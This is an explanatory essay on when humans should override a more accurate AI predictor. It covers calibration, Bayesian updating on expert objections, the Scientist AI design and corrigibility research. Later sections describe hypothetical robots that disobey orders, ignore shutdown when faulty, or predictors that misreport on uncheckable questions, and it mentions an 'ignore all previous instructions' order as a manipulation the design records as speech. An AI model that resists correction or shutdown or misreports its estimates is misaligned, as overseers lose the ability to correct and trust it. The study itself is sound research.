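# When humans should override the beliefs of a more accurate AI predictor

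## What it means to override a predictor's belief

An AI predictor is a system that takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true. By design, it has no goals of its own and takes no actions. Some researchers want to build very capable predictors, both as scientific tools and as safety checks on AI systems that do act. The people who oversee such a predictor will sometimes think one of its answers is wrong, and they may want the power to force a different one. Using that power reduces accuracy if the predictor is right more often than they are, but it may be their only protection if the predictor has a fault that nobody has detected.

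Suppose a drug company submits the statement "this drug is safe for the liver at the planned dose" and the predictor returns 98%. A respected toxicologist says the statement is false. The first patients are due to receive the drug next week, and someone at the company proposes to override the predictor. Whether that is wise depends on what the 98% means and what the override would change.

### What the 98% means

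The number should be a *posterior*, the probability of a statement once Bayes' rule has taken account of all the available evidence. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes the ideal version. Each theory that could explain the data gets a weight equal to the probability it gives the data, multiplied by a simplicity factor that shrinks exponentially as the theory's description gets longer. The answer to a question is the weighted average of the theories' answers. A figure of 98% could mean that theories with 96% of the weight imply the drug is certainly safe, while the rest give it a 50% chance of being safe. No computer can list all the theories, so in practice a neural network has to approximate the average.

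A predictor has good *calibration* if its stated probabilities agree with frequencies: of the statements it puts at 98%, about 98 in 100 are true. Calibration alone is cheap. If half the drugs of some class are safe, a predictor that answers 50% every time has perfect calibration and is useless. A measure of accuracy also has to reward telling the safe drugs from the unsafe ones, and forecasters mostly use the *Brier score*, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with 1 for true and 0 for false. Lower is better. If the toxicologist would put the statement at 5%, the scores for this one case are:

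- Drug safe: predictor (1 − 0.98)² = 0.0004, toxicologist (1 − 0.05)² = 0.9025.
- Drug unsafe: predictor (0 − 0.98)² = 0.9604, toxicologist (0 − 0.05)² = 0.0025.

Only an average over many questions supports the claim that a predictor is more accurate than its overseers, because a single outcome can make either look very accurate.

Computers have predicted better than people for years in narrow fields such as weather forecasting, but the claim that they do so on general questions about the world is new. In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported a Brier score, where lower is better, of 0.101 for the best language model in its sample and 0.081 for superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*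 found no statistically significant difference between the top AI systems and superforecasters, which is weaker evidence than a finding that the AI systems are better. In September 2026, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup, an open forecasting tournament, for the first time, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the institute compares AI systems that keep improving with a human baseline frozen in 2024. The objection is fair, though Good Judgment sells human forecasts. It doesn't apply to the tournament, where people and machines answered the same live questions, but tournaments are also rough evidence. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), written by a forecaster who works with one of the AI forecasting firms, likens them to exhibition matches. It nonetheless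 treats the usefulness of AI forecasters as settled and asks how much human supervision they still need.

A predictor that is more accurate than the toxicologist on average may still be wrong in her case. If a calibrated predictor puts a hundred statements at 98%, about two of them will be false, and its record doesn't show which two. She may be objecting to one of those. She may also have *private information*, evidence about this case that the predictor lacks, such as a call from a clinic that morning. The record also measures accuracy only on the kinds of question it includes. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems match or beat the best people on ordinary forecasting questions, but that this has not yet been shown for conditional questions, which ask how one event would change the chance of another. Still, someone who knows nothing about the dispute except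 the two track records on questions of this kind should bet on the predictor.

### Three things an override can change

The toxicologist could use *evidence correction*, which means giving the predictor new information, either liver readings that nobody had entered or simply her own statement that the drug is unsafe. The predictor then updates by its own rules, and its answer changes as much as the new information warrants, which may be a lot or hardly at all.

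A *belief override*, or forced correction, bypasses those rules. The company sets the probability to 5%, whatever the predictor's evidence implies, and anyone who later asks about the drug gets that number.

The company could also postpone the trial without changing the 98% estimate, which would be a *decision override*. A manager could accept the estimate as correct and still think that a 2% chance of liver damage is too high to go ahead. Some organisations might allow decision overrides only in the cautious direction. Under this rule, called a *one-way veto*, a person could halt a trial that the predictor had rated safe but could not start one that it had rated dangerous.

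The difference between correcting the evidence and forcing the belief has an exact counterpart in probability theory. *The Mathematics of Changing one's Mind* (Jacobs, 2018) compares two rules for updating on uncertain evidence. Under the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's rule, a person states what the probability of something should be after seeing the evidence, then adjusts other beliefs to fit. Under the computer scientist Judea Pearl's method, the person states only how strong the evidence is, and the result depends on both that strength and the prior belief.

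Jacobs considers a disease that 1% of people have and a test that comes out positive for 90% of the sick and 5% of the healthy. A clear positive result raises the probability of disease to about 15%. If someone reads the test in the dark and is only 80% sure that it was positive, Jeffrey's rule gives a 12% probability of disease and Pearl's gives 3%. They differ because they treat the chance of a positive result before anyone looked, about 6%, differently. Jeffrey's rule replaces it with 80%. Pearl's method treats "80% sure" as evidence four times as probable if the test was positive as if it was negative. Combining that evidence with the 6% gives about a 20% chance that the test was positive.

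A belief override has the form of Jeffrey's rule, and an evidence correction has the form of Pearl's. Chan and Darwiche (2003) analysed both in *On the Revision of Probabilistic Beliefs Using Uncertain Evidence*. On their account, which Jacobs quotes from a later version, Jeffrey's rule asks a person to specify the effect of the evidence on belief, and that effect depends on earlier beliefs as well as on the evidence. So a toxicologist who replaces 98% with 5% is implicitly taking a position on everything that went into the 98%. Replacing the old number is right if she reached 5% by weighing all of that material along with her own. If 5% reflects only her own evidence, it should enter the calculation as one more item.

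People rarely say which of the two they mean, but the choice affects what happens when further judgments are added. Jacobs notes that the order in which evidence is entered doesn't affect the result under Pearl's method but can under repeated uses of Jeffrey's rule. If the toxicologist forces 5% and a colleague then forces 60%, the answer is 60%; in the opposite order, it is 5%. If the probability has already been forced to 98%, a colleague who independently arrives at 98% leaves it unchanged, although his agreement is evidence and should raise it. Replacement does have legitimate uses. Jacobs cites a design for networks of software agents in which one agent's belief about a shared variable replaces another's, which makes sense if the designers have good reason to treat the sender as the authority on that variable.

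### How a Scientist AI would store the objection

The most developed proposal for a predictor that treats human statements as fallible evidence is the *Scientist AI*, from the research organisation LawZero and its scientific director, Yoshua Bengio. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives a basic example in which the system receives the statement that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030 and returns a probability of 0.05.

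How the designers prepare the data matters for overrides. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) require every record to take one of two forms. *Factual syntax* is for direct measurements, the output of executed programs and proven statements. Almost everything else becomes a *communication act*, which records that a particular source said something, along with the venue and date. Their example is a claim by the Flat Earth Society that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward. The record commits the system to the fact that the society wrote this, but not to any claim about the Earth.

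The predictor treats the truth of a claim as a *latent variable*, something it cannot observe and has to infer. Whenever it works out why somebody asserted a claim, it must include "the claim is true" among the possible explanations, alongside others such as error or group loyalty, and so must assign the claim a probability. The designers need this rule because the data in history or psychology consist of little except what people have said. Factual syntax can also express these unobserved claims, so a user can ask whether a drug is safe without asking what people would say about it. Repetition alone does not make the predictor believe a claim. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the model would not believe the Earth is flat even if a large number of people said so, because a shared false belief within a group explains their statements better, given everything else in the data about the planet.

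If the toxicologist types "the statement is false", the system stores "the toxicologist said that the statement is false". LawZero presents this as a defence against manipulation, because the system records an order to ignore all previous instructions only as something somebody wrote, and it does not flatter a user who opens with "I believe". But the system treats a legitimate overseer's words the same way, so the overseer cannot change the answer just by giving an order.

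Each query to the predictor consists of a statement and a context, which can include the record of what she said. The predictor keeps no memory between queries, so the record would affect only that query. To make the effect last, the company would have to add the record to the dataset for a later training run. In either case, the author, venue and date let the predictor decide how much weight to give her as a source. Forcing the answer to 5% would instead require retraining the network towards that number, having the surrounding code replace the output, or entering her words in factual syntax as though they were a measurement. The last method would lower the answer to zero, because a Bayesian predictor that takes "the drug is unsafe" as an observed fact has to assign zero probability to the drug being safe.

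Much of this is still a specification. Bengio and colleagues describe what the sorting of data must achieve but give no finished algorithm for it, and any real network would only approximate the posterior it is trained to match.

### What one expert's word is worth

The idea of treating an expert's opinion as data is much older than the Scientist AI. *Learning from Experts* (Valsecchi, 2008) traces it to work by Morris in the 1970s, which compared consulting an expert to performing an experiment. In that literature, the listener is a layperson who knows less than the expert. With an AI predictor, the listener may know more than the expert, but the calculation is the same. The listener needs to know how likely the expert would be to make the statement if the claim were true, and how likely if it were false.

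Suppose the toxicologist calls 90% of false statements false and mistakenly calls 10% of true statements false. Her objection is then nine times as probable if the drug is unsafe as if it is safe. This *likelihood ratio* of 9 is the only thing the calculation needs from her. A 98% probability that the drug is safe means odds of 98 to 2, or 49:1. Dividing by 9 lowers the odds to about 5.4:1, or a probability of about 84%.

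Counting cases gives the same answer. Among 1,000 statements to which a calibrated predictor assigns a 98% probability, about 980 are true and 20 are false. The toxicologist would object to 98 of the true ones and 18 of the false ones. Although she is a good judge, 98 of her 116 objections (84%) would be mistaken, because true statements so heavily outnumber false ones. Her objection still raises the estimated risk of liver damage from 2% to about 16%, which could easily be reason enough to postpone a trial.

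Forcing the answer to 5% puts the odds at 1:19. Moving the odds there from 49:1 by evidence alone requires a likelihood ratio of 49 × 19 = 931. For her objection to justify that change, a toxicologist who catches 90% of false statements would have to object to fewer than one in a thousand true statements. The table holds the share of false statements she catches at 90% and varies how often she objects to true ones.

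| She objects to true statements | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the drug is safe, after her objection |
|---|---|---|
| 45% of the time | 2 | 96% |
| 10% of the time | 9 | 84% |
| 1% of the time | 90 | 35% |
| 0.1% of the time | 900 | 5% |

These rates are hard to obtain. Valsecchi notes that a listener often has little evidence of an expert's past performance, in which case the likelihood ratio is a guess. The survey also reports a definition by the statistician Dennis Lindley, under which an expert is "probability calibrated" for a listener who would adopt the expert's opinion. A belief override treats the human as probability calibrated, whether or not the human's record supports it.

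Dividing by 9 assumes that, given whether the drug is safe, the toxicologist's errors are independent of the evidence behind the 98%. If she formed her view by reading an animal study that the predictor had already counted, her objection counts that study twice. Valsecchi's extreme example is a yes-man, who strengthens the listener's opinion by repeating it, without adding any information. The toxicologist's usual error rate may also be wrong for this drug. If its chemistry resembles that of a notorious poison in a way that regularly alarms experts for no good reason, she might object to 45% of the safe drugs that look like it, and her objection should lower the answer only to 96%. Her objection should count for more if she has private information, since a clear result from her own laboratory could put her in the third row of the table or lower.

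Independence matters even more when several experts object. Two toxicologists with the same error rates and separate grounds for objecting would lower the probability to 38%. Three would lower it to about 6%, so their objections alone would bring it close to the forced value. Three who had all read the same article would leave it near 84%. The calculation also assumes that the experts are honest. Valsecchi describes an analysis by Bayarri and DeGroot in which experts whose future influence depends on their past record can gain by misreporting their beliefs.

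### Three positions, four questions of fact

All of this arithmetic depends on the 98% being honestly reported and well calibrated. People who disagree about overrides mostly disagree about how far to accept that assumption. Some would follow the predictor, arguing that people who overrule a more accurate source will make more mistakes than they prevent. Others would keep an unconditional override over both beliefs and decisions, because a predictor that nobody can fully check might be wrong in ways that its own rules would never correct. They draw on the idea of *corrigibility*, which means that an AI system accepts correction or shutdown by its overseers and does not work against it. A third position would let people correct the evidence or overrule the decision as freely as they like, but not override the belief directly.

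Four questions of fact divide them:

1. Do human overrides lower accuracy in practice? The calculation above predicts that they will if people force answers as far as 5%, but people choose which answers to contest, and they may choose well.
2. Can people tell when the predictor is wrong? An override that they used only on the two false statements in every hundred would cost nothing.
3. Does a forced correction damage the predictor's other answers? The safety of one drug bears on the chemistry of its relatives, and a false value planted in one place could spread.
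4. Can anyone check the predictor's accuracy where it matters most? Calibration shows up only over many outcomes, and the disasters that overseers fear most are rare or have never happened.

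## The case for following the more accurate predictor

The argument that people should not overrule a more accurate source is older than AI. In 1954, the psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, which compared two ways of forecasting outcomes such as a student's grades or a prisoner's conduct on parole. Either an experienced person studies the case and forms a judgement, or a fixed formula turns a few recorded facts into a prediction.

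Meehl had only about 20 comparisons, but the formula did at least as well as the people in all of them. *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* quotes a preface he added in 1996, which reports that later studies overwhelmingly agreed. Of 136 studies from many fields, no more than 5% favoured the clinicians. The winning formulas were often crude. In one comparison, the equation used the kind of rough impressions that psychiatric staff formed every day, and it still clearly beat the staff. Evidently, people can make useful observations and still be worse than a formula at combining them.

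Most of this evidence compares human judgement with a formula, but an overseer sees the predictor's answer before deciding whether to change it. She could in principle keep its right answers and fix some of the wrong ones. Meehl and the psychologists Robyn Dawes and David Faust discussed this arrangement in a 1989 article in *Science*. They concluded that clinicians who are free to depart from a formula find too many exceptions, and that their wrong changes outnumber their right ones. They accepted that clinicians who overrode the formula more sparingly might do better than it, but thought that nobody had tested this properly.

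### What deference commits a person to

Philosophers have approached the same problem by asking when a rational person should adopt another source's opinions. The extreme case is a known objective chance. Someone who knows that a coin has a 50% chance of landing heads should be 50% confident of heads. This rule is called the Principal Principle. *Two mistakes about credence and chance* (Hall, 2004) describes it as the central link between objective chance and rational belief.

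Deferring to advisers is harder, because they may lack information that the listener has. In *Reflection and Disagreement*, Elga (2006) distinguishes deferring to an adviser's judgement from deferring to everything about her opinion. In the version published in 2007, he gives a local weather forecaster as an example of someone he defers to completely. If her probability of rain is 60%, Elga's is too. That makes sense as long as he has no relevant information that she lacks. If he has just seen a storm coming over the hills, he should treat her as what he calls a *guru* and believe what he expects she would believe if she had his extra evidence.

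The toxicologist who objected to the 98% safety estimate could treat the predictor as a guru, by asking what it would estimate if it had her laboratory result. If the predictor accepts new evidence, she can enter the result and find out, whereas she would have to guess how a human adviser she couldn't reach would respond.

*Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) offers a practical test under which a person defers to an expert if, for any decision, she would rather have it made using the expert's probabilities than her own. The paper likens this to granting power of attorney. In one example, a person is 50–50 between two possibilities, A and B. She knows that the expert is 90% confident of A if A is true, and 80% confident of B if B is true. The expert is closer to the truth than she is in either case, so she should be happy to let the expert place her bets.

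They prove that a person who defers in this sense must also expect the expert's estimates to be more accurate than her own, on any reasonable measure of accuracy, and that the reverse holds too. An overseer therefore can't consistently accept that a predictor is more accurate in this strong sense and still prefer to decide without it. She can, however, defer only on some subjects. Dorst and colleagues point out that people trust a weather forecaster about tomorrow's weather, but not about whether to throw out last weekend's bananas. It can also be reasonable to let a source decide a limited range of questions without adopting its exact probabilities.

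But the test compares handing over a decision with making it alone, and an overseer can also look at the predictor's answer and then decide. In the example with A and B, the expert is 90% confident of A only if A is true. Someone who saw that 90% could therefore be certain of A, and profit by paying 95 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if A is true. The expert, at 90%, would turn it down. So a person can have good reason to prefer the expert's decisions to her own unaided ones, and still do better by hearing its advice and sometimes departing from it. Whether she should depart from it depends on how much she knows that the expert doesn't.

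### How strong the private information has to be

Take a question with a yes or no answer, where a wrong yes costs as much as a wrong no. The predictor gives yes a probability *p* above 50%, and the overseer has private information that points to no. Let *L* be the likelihood ratio of her information in favour of no, given everything that the predictor has already counted. By Bayes' rule:

odds of yes, after her information = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] ÷ *L*

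She should switch the answer to no only if these odds are below 1:1. This happens when *L*, the likelihood ratio by which her private information favours no, is greater than the predictor's odds for yes, *p* / (1 − *p*). If the predictor gives yes a probability of 60%, *L* must be greater than 1.5. The threshold rises to 4 at 80%, 19 at 95%, and 49 at 98%.

The toxicologist's objection had a likelihood ratio of 9, so it could overturn an answer the predictor held at less than 90%, but not one at 98%. Two such objections on independent grounds would have a combined ratio of 81, enough to overturn the 98% answer. The rule applies to the final yes or no. Private information too weak to reverse the answer should still change the probability, and if one kind of mistake is worse than the other, the threshold moves.

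If the predictor's evidence already includes everything the overseer knows, and the predictor has weighed it correctly, *L* is 1 in every case. Of the answers that a calibrated predictor gives at 95%, the ones she chooses to reverse will then be right 95% of the time on average, whether she chooses them by experience, by a checklist or by tossing a coin, because none of these methods adds information about the truth. If she reverses 100 of them, she can expect 5 right answers instead of 95. She will correct some errors, but no rule for choosing overrides can raise her expected accuracy.

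That result requires the predictor to have used the information, not just to have had access to it. A neural network may have trained on a paper about liver toxicity and still give it the wrong weight. A human who weighs the paper more accurately could then help improve the prediction, even though both had the same text.

### Why good reviewers can lower accuracy

Overseers can usually spot some of a predictor's errors, but their overrides can still lower accuracy. Suppose a predictor answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions and gets 900 right. Its overseers override 150 answers, of which 60 were wrong and 90 were right. They are good at spotting mistakes, since 40% of the answers they override were wrong, four times the 10% expected if they chose at random. But they correct only 60 answers and spoil 90, so the number of right answers falls from 900 to 870, and accuracy drops from 90% to 87%.

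The overseers break even only if at least half of the answers they override are wrong. They object to 60% of the predictor's wrong answers and 10% of its right ones, so an objection multiplies the odds that an answer is wrong by 6. The predictor is right 90% of the time, so those odds rise from 1:9 to 6:9, which means that only 40% of the answers they object to are wrong. They would therefore do better to follow the predictor, as they would under the accuracy rule.

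The same people would help if the predictor were weaker. In the table, their skill stays the same (they object to 60% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones), and only the predictor's accuracy changes.

| Right answers before overrides, out of 1,000 | Errors corrected | Right answers spoiled | Right answers after overrides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 120 | 80 | 840 |
| 900 | 60 | 90 | 870 |
| 980 | 12 | 98 | 894 |

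Overriding adds four percentage points to the accuracy of the weakest predictor and subtracts more than eight from that of the strongest. As predictors improve, overseers who keep overriding in the same way will eventually do harm, even if they are no worse at their job. They may not notice, because they still catch real errors, including a dozen in the last row.

The table treats all of a predictor's answers as equally certain. Real predictors give some answers with 60% confidence and others with 99%, and if they are well calibrated, most of their errors are among the less confident answers. A likelihood ratio of 6 is enough to overturn any answer below about 86%. The overseers could therefore improve on the predictor by overriding only its less confident answers, which is a version of the sparing use that Dawes, Faust and Meehl thought might work. This depends on the overseers judging the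 uncertain cases as well as they judge the others. They may not, since whatever makes a question hard for the predictor may also make it hard for them.

### The broken leg

Meehl himself gave the standard example of an override that is clearly right. A formula may predict very well whether someone will go to a movie in the next week, but anyone who knows that the person has a broken leg will predict better. *The Value of Context* (Iakovlev and Liang, 2024) quotes this version of the example from the surgeon Atul Gawande.

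The accuracy rule supports overriding the formula when the overseer knows about a broken leg that the formula didn't take into account. Suppose the formula gives a 90% chance that the person will go out, and a broken leg is 100 times as common among people who stay at home as among people who go out. Learning about the leg lowers the odds of going out from 9:1 to 9:100, a probability of about 8%. Ignoring the leg because of the formula's record would be a mistake, and nobody who argues for following the more accurate predictor recommends it.

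People who favour following the formula doubt that most supposed exceptions resemble the broken leg. Anyone can verify that a leg is broken, everyone agrees on how it affects a trip to the cinema, and the formula doesn't account for it. By contrast, a parole officer might override a formula because a prisoner seems to have reformed. That impression is hard to verify, and nobody has measured how well such impressions predict reoffending. It may also come from months of good behaviour that the formula has already counted.

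To beat the formula, an overseer has to know that something unusual is keeping this person at home this week, not just that something might be. The formula's 10% chance of staying at home already covers broken legs, flu and every other reason that kept people in the original data from going out. Yet almost any case looks unusual to someone who studies it closely enough. If 10 cases in 1,000 involve a fact as decisive as a broken leg, a reviewer who overrides the formula in 150 is acting on weaker evidence in at least 140 of them. Defenders of the formula therefore expect people to find too many exceptions, which field studies can test.

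### When knowing the context beats having more data

A doctor might answer that the broken leg is only the most obvious example of a general advantage. She can ask each patient about whatever seems to matter, while an algorithm uses the same inputs for everyone. Iakovlev and Liang, economists at Northwestern University, built a model to work out how much this flexibility is worth.

In the model, each patient has a long list of yes-or-no characteristics, and an unknown function of the whole list determines how ill the patient is. The doctor and the algorithm both get the standard facts, such as test results. The algorithm also gets a large share of the remaining facts, the same ones for every patient. The doctor gets a smaller share, but hers can differ from patient to patient. The model favors her by assuming that her conversation with the patient brings out whichever facts help the patient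 most. The *value of context* is how much better off the patient is than with an evaluation based on the standard facts alone.

Their main theorem is that the expected value of context shrinks towards zero as the list of facts gets longer. Suppose there are 20 non-standard facts and the doctor can learn up to two of them. She can choose which facts to learn in 211 ways, any of which might turn out to be revealing. But if she learns two, the 18 that remain unknown can combine in 262,144 ways. Her best estimate is an average over all of these combinations, and an average over so many comes out nearly the same whichever two facts she learns. A longer list gives her more choices, but the averaging shrinks the differences between them even faster. The theorem extends to the patient in the population who stands to gain most from context.

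A patient who wants an accurate diagnosis should therefore prefer the algorithm once the list of facts is long enough. If the doctor learns 10% of the facts and the algorithm learns 90%, then under mild assumptions about the patient's preferences, the patient should prefer the algorithm with as few as 14 facts. Someone who doesn't want accuracy may reasonably choose the human. For example, in the model, a risk-averse worker whose wage equals his evaluation prefers the evaluator with less information, because her evaluations vary less.

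All this assumes that the patient doesn't know beforehand which of the non-standard facts matter, or in which direction. The broken leg violates that assumption because everybody knows its effect. So does the paper's example of a patient who lived near Chernobyl during the 1986 disaster and knows that this raises the risk of thyroid disease. Human context can also be valuable if only a few facts matter and one conversation can cover them all, as when a job candidate is sure that just ten of his unlisted characteristics bear on his ability. But a patient who has already mentioned the facts with known effects should expect little benefit from mentioning others.

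An overseer who can name a fact, knows which way it should change the prediction and knows that the predictor lacks it may have a broken-leg case, but one who believes only that the case is special probably doesn't.

Iakovlev and Liang also apply the result to human supervision. If a manager identifies further inputs that an algorithm should have had, the value of context measures how wrong the algorithm was without them, and their theorem implies that it was typically not very wrong. But the theorem averages over all the ways the facts might be related to the outcome, so one missing fact can still reverse the answer in a particular case. The model leaves out information that only the human can get, such as records that privacy rules keep from the algorithm. It also assumes that both evaluators draw the correct conclusions from the facts they have, so it doesn't support deferring to an algorithm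 that reasons badly.

The assumption that a predictor has a fixed list of inputs is also becoming less realistic. Iakovlev and Liang note that people can explain their circumstances to a language model much as they would to a doctor. A predictor built like the Scientist AI could receive a report of the broken leg as evidence. If it weighs the report properly, people can handle even the broken leg, the best example of a justified override, by correcting the predictor's evidence instead of overruling it.

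### What the argument takes for granted

The accuracy rule takes the predictor's stated probability at face value, which is reasonable only if its measured accuracy carries over to the case at hand. Suppose an overseer thinks there is a 10% chance that a question is of an unfamiliar kind, on which the predictor's answers are no better than a coin toss. Then even if the predictor reports 100%, she should assign its answer a probability of only 0.9 × 100% + 0.1 × 50% = 95%, or odds of 19:1. Overturning a reported 99.9% would take evidence with a likelihood ratio above 999 if she had no such doubt, but a ratio of 19 is enough if she does. When the predictor is very confident, her doubt about whether its record applies therefore affects her conclusion far more than whether it reports 99.9% or 99.99%.

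Defenders of the predictor can reply that unfamiliar questions are unfamiliar to people too. A new chemical structure that misleads the predictor may also mislead the toxicologist. Doubt about unfamiliar cases therefore favours an override only if there is reason to think the predictor handles them worse than the person does.

The argument also depends on the predictor reporting what it computes. A system might form an accurate estimate but return a different number because of a software fault, tampering, or training that rewarded something other than accuracy. If this happened at random, the misreports would lower its measured accuracy like any other errors, and the calculations above would need no change. If it happened mainly on questions whose answers nobody could check, the system's record would look excellent but would not show how reliable its reports on those questions were.

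Dorst and colleagues describe an extreme case, an *anti-expert* who always gives 80% to whichever of two possibilities is false. A person who is 50–50 and knows this about the source should make the decision herself, however much information the source has. An overseer will seldom know that she is dealing with an anti-expert, but even a suspicion should make her less confident in the predictor's answer. If she thinks there is a 10% chance that the predictor has reversed its answer to the question in front of her, a reported 100% should leave her at most 90% confident, or odds of 9:1. The toxicologist's objection, with its likelihood ratio of 9, would bring that down to an even chance. She can't tell from the predictor's track record whether 10% is the right figure, because the record contains only questions that somebody was able to check.

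## The case for an override that always works

If the toxicologist enters her objection as evidence, the predictor weights it by its estimate of her reliability. If that estimate is wrong, she may be unable to correct the predictor, whatever she tells it. An unconditional override would take effect regardless of the estimate.

Her objection should lower the 98% safety estimate to about 84%. But perhaps the predictor learned from cases in which toxicologists objected mostly to harmless drugs, and now treats an objection as nine times as probable if the drug is safe. Her objection then raises the estimate to about 99.8%. If two colleagues also object on separate grounds, it rises above 99.99%. Complaining that the predictor has misinterpreted their objections may not help, because a Scientist AI would store the complaint as another statement by toxicologists. New liver readings could still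 correct the estimate, unless the fault also affects how the predictor uses them.

Most of the theory behind this view concerns AI agents, which act to achieve goals and so could have reason to resist correction. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) quotes a 2015 paper by Nate Soares and colleagues, which defines a corrigible system as one that "cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention". The creators therefore decide what counts as a correction, even if the system's calculations imply that they are mistaken.

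### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, asked whether a machine could have an incentive to accept correction without anyone forcing it to. In their model, a robot's goal is to benefit a human, but it is unsure whether a particular action would do so. The human knows. The robot has three options:

- Act immediately, bypassing the human, who gets the value of the action whether it is good or bad.
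- Switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- Announce the action and wait. The human can then switch the robot off, for 0, or let it go ahead.

Suppose an action is worth either +10 or −10 to the human, and the robot thinks there is a 70% chance that it is good. Acting immediately is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4 on average. A rational human allows the action only if it is good, so waiting for the human to decide is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7. The robot gains 3 by waiting because the human blocks the action if it is bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting for a rational human is never worse than the other options, and that it is strictly better whenever the robot is unsure whether the action is good or bad.

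The gain shrinks as the robot becomes more certain, and it can turn into a loss if the human makes mistakes. The last column of the table assumes the human chooses wrongly 10% of the time, whether the action is good or bad.

| Robot's probability that the action is good | Act immediately | Wait for a human who never errs | Wait for a human who errs 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 4 | 7 | 6 |
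| 90% | 8 | 9 | 8 |
| 95% | 9 | 9.5 | 8.5 |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 8.9 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 9 |

In this example, the robot does better by waiting only if the human errs less often than the robot's own best guess does. A robot that is 95% sure should wait only for someone with an error rate below 5%, whose decisions have a likelihood ratio above 19. An overseer must meet the same threshold to overturn a 95% prediction under the accuracy rule. So the game gives a machine a reason to defer only to people who know better than it does, which is not enough to justify an unconditional override.

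The original model allows for a whole range of possible values, and its human errs mostly when little is at stake. If the robot's belief about the action's value follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², then

incentive to wait = σ² × *r* − |μ| × *c*

where *r* measures how steeply the human's chance of allowing the action rises with its value, and *c* is the probability that she overrides the robot's best guess. The second term is what the robot would lose if overrides came at random, like lightning strikes. The first is what it gains because her overrides depend on what is good for her. If the robot is nearly certain, or her choices have little to do with the action's value, the loss is larger than the gain. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which would be irresponsible to offer the toddler an off switch.

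*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar result for a machine that estimates a human's preferences from what she communicates. If she is not fully rational, the machine will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about those preferences. But designers can't solve the problem by making a machine as uncertain as possible. In the simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and extra uncertainty reduced its usefulness more when it had more actions to choose from. A predictor that exaggerated its uncertainty would be poorly calibrated.

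### Obedience when the model is wrong

The robot in the off-switch game starts with a correct model of what it doesn't know. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies what happens when that model may be wrong. In each round of the paper's game, a human orders an action, and a robot either carries it out or does something else. The robot uses the orders to estimate how much the human cares about various features of the actions.

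If a robot's model is correct and it makes the best use of this information, it never does worse on average than a robot that always obeys, and it does better if the human sometimes gives bad orders. Eventually it follows her only when her order is the best one. Milli and colleagues therefore say, as defenders of the accurate predictor do, that blind obedience can make outcomes worse.

In simulations, robots disobeyed more than they should have when their models lacked some of the features the human cared about, and they could do worse than a blindly obedient robot. For example, a delivery robot might compare routes by time and cost, while its owner also cares about noise near a hospital. When she orders the slower, quieter route, the order looks like a mistake to the robot. More orders of this kind would make her look less reliable, although she is right each time. Robots with extra, irrelevant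 features in their models were more obedient than they needed to be, but they still did better than a blindly obedient robot.

Milli and colleagues also tested a safeguard. The robot obeys for the first ten rounds and checks whether its estimation method, applied to each order separately, would have led it to choose the ordered action. If the robot has the right features, some set of preferences nearly always makes a single order sensible. Frequent failures therefore suggest that features are missing, so the robot keeps obeying. This improved results when features were missing and worsened them only slightly when none were. They conclude that machines should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but that for now designers should make them err on the side of obedience.

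The safeguard only works if the part of the system that runs the check is sound. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a robot that can't distinguish a good action from a bad one and always performs the bad one. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is a family of models in which a machine learns a person's goals from her behaviour.) The robot records both actions as the same one, so when the human chooses the good action, the robot has predicted her perfectly by its own records. It therefore passes the test and keeps performing the bad action. If the good action were shutting down, the robot would ignore shutdown orders indefinitely.

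### A button that doesn't depend on the machine's reasoning

Carey also shows that a simple programming error can remove a robot's incentive to obey. The robot can take a modest action, which is always worth 1, or an ambitious one, which is worth 2 or −50 depending on which of two equally likely sets of preferences the human has. The programmers enter these values correctly in 90% of cases, but in the other 10% a sign error makes the robot count the −50 as +54.

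The faulty robot always takes the ambitious action, whatever the human orders, because it calculates that the action is worth either 2 or 54. The human loses 50 in half of the cases where the robot is faulty, or 5% of all cases, which is an average loss of 2.5 across all cases. She can never gain more than 2, so no strategy makes the game worth playing. Letting her ask the robot to shut down doesn't help, because the faulty robot calculates that obeying would give up 2 or 54. The robot is still uncertain about her preferences, as it should be under the theory, but the error is in something it treats as certain.

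A hard-coded button does help. The human orders the modest action and presses the button if the robot does anything else. She then gets 1 from a working robot and 0 from a faulty one, for an average of 0.9.

The protection disappears if the robot can avoid the situations in which the button works. Carey considers a large bonus for shutting down, but then even a robot that was working properly would shut down and achieve nothing. The bonus could instead equal what the robot expects to lose by shutting down. That works if getting round the button would leave the robot slightly worse off, but fails if it would leave the robot slightly better off, for instance because it can reuse the button's parts.

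Carey leaves this problem unsolved and recommends a small, simple shutdown module whose code people can verify. The rest of the system should have no incentive to remove or damage it, and a slight incentive to keep it, even if much else in the design is wrong.

I think the strongest argument for an unconditional override is that people can correct a system only if some part of it works, and they can check a small module more thoroughly than a whole system of beliefs and values. This argument doesn't claim that people are usually right.

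### Fully updated deference

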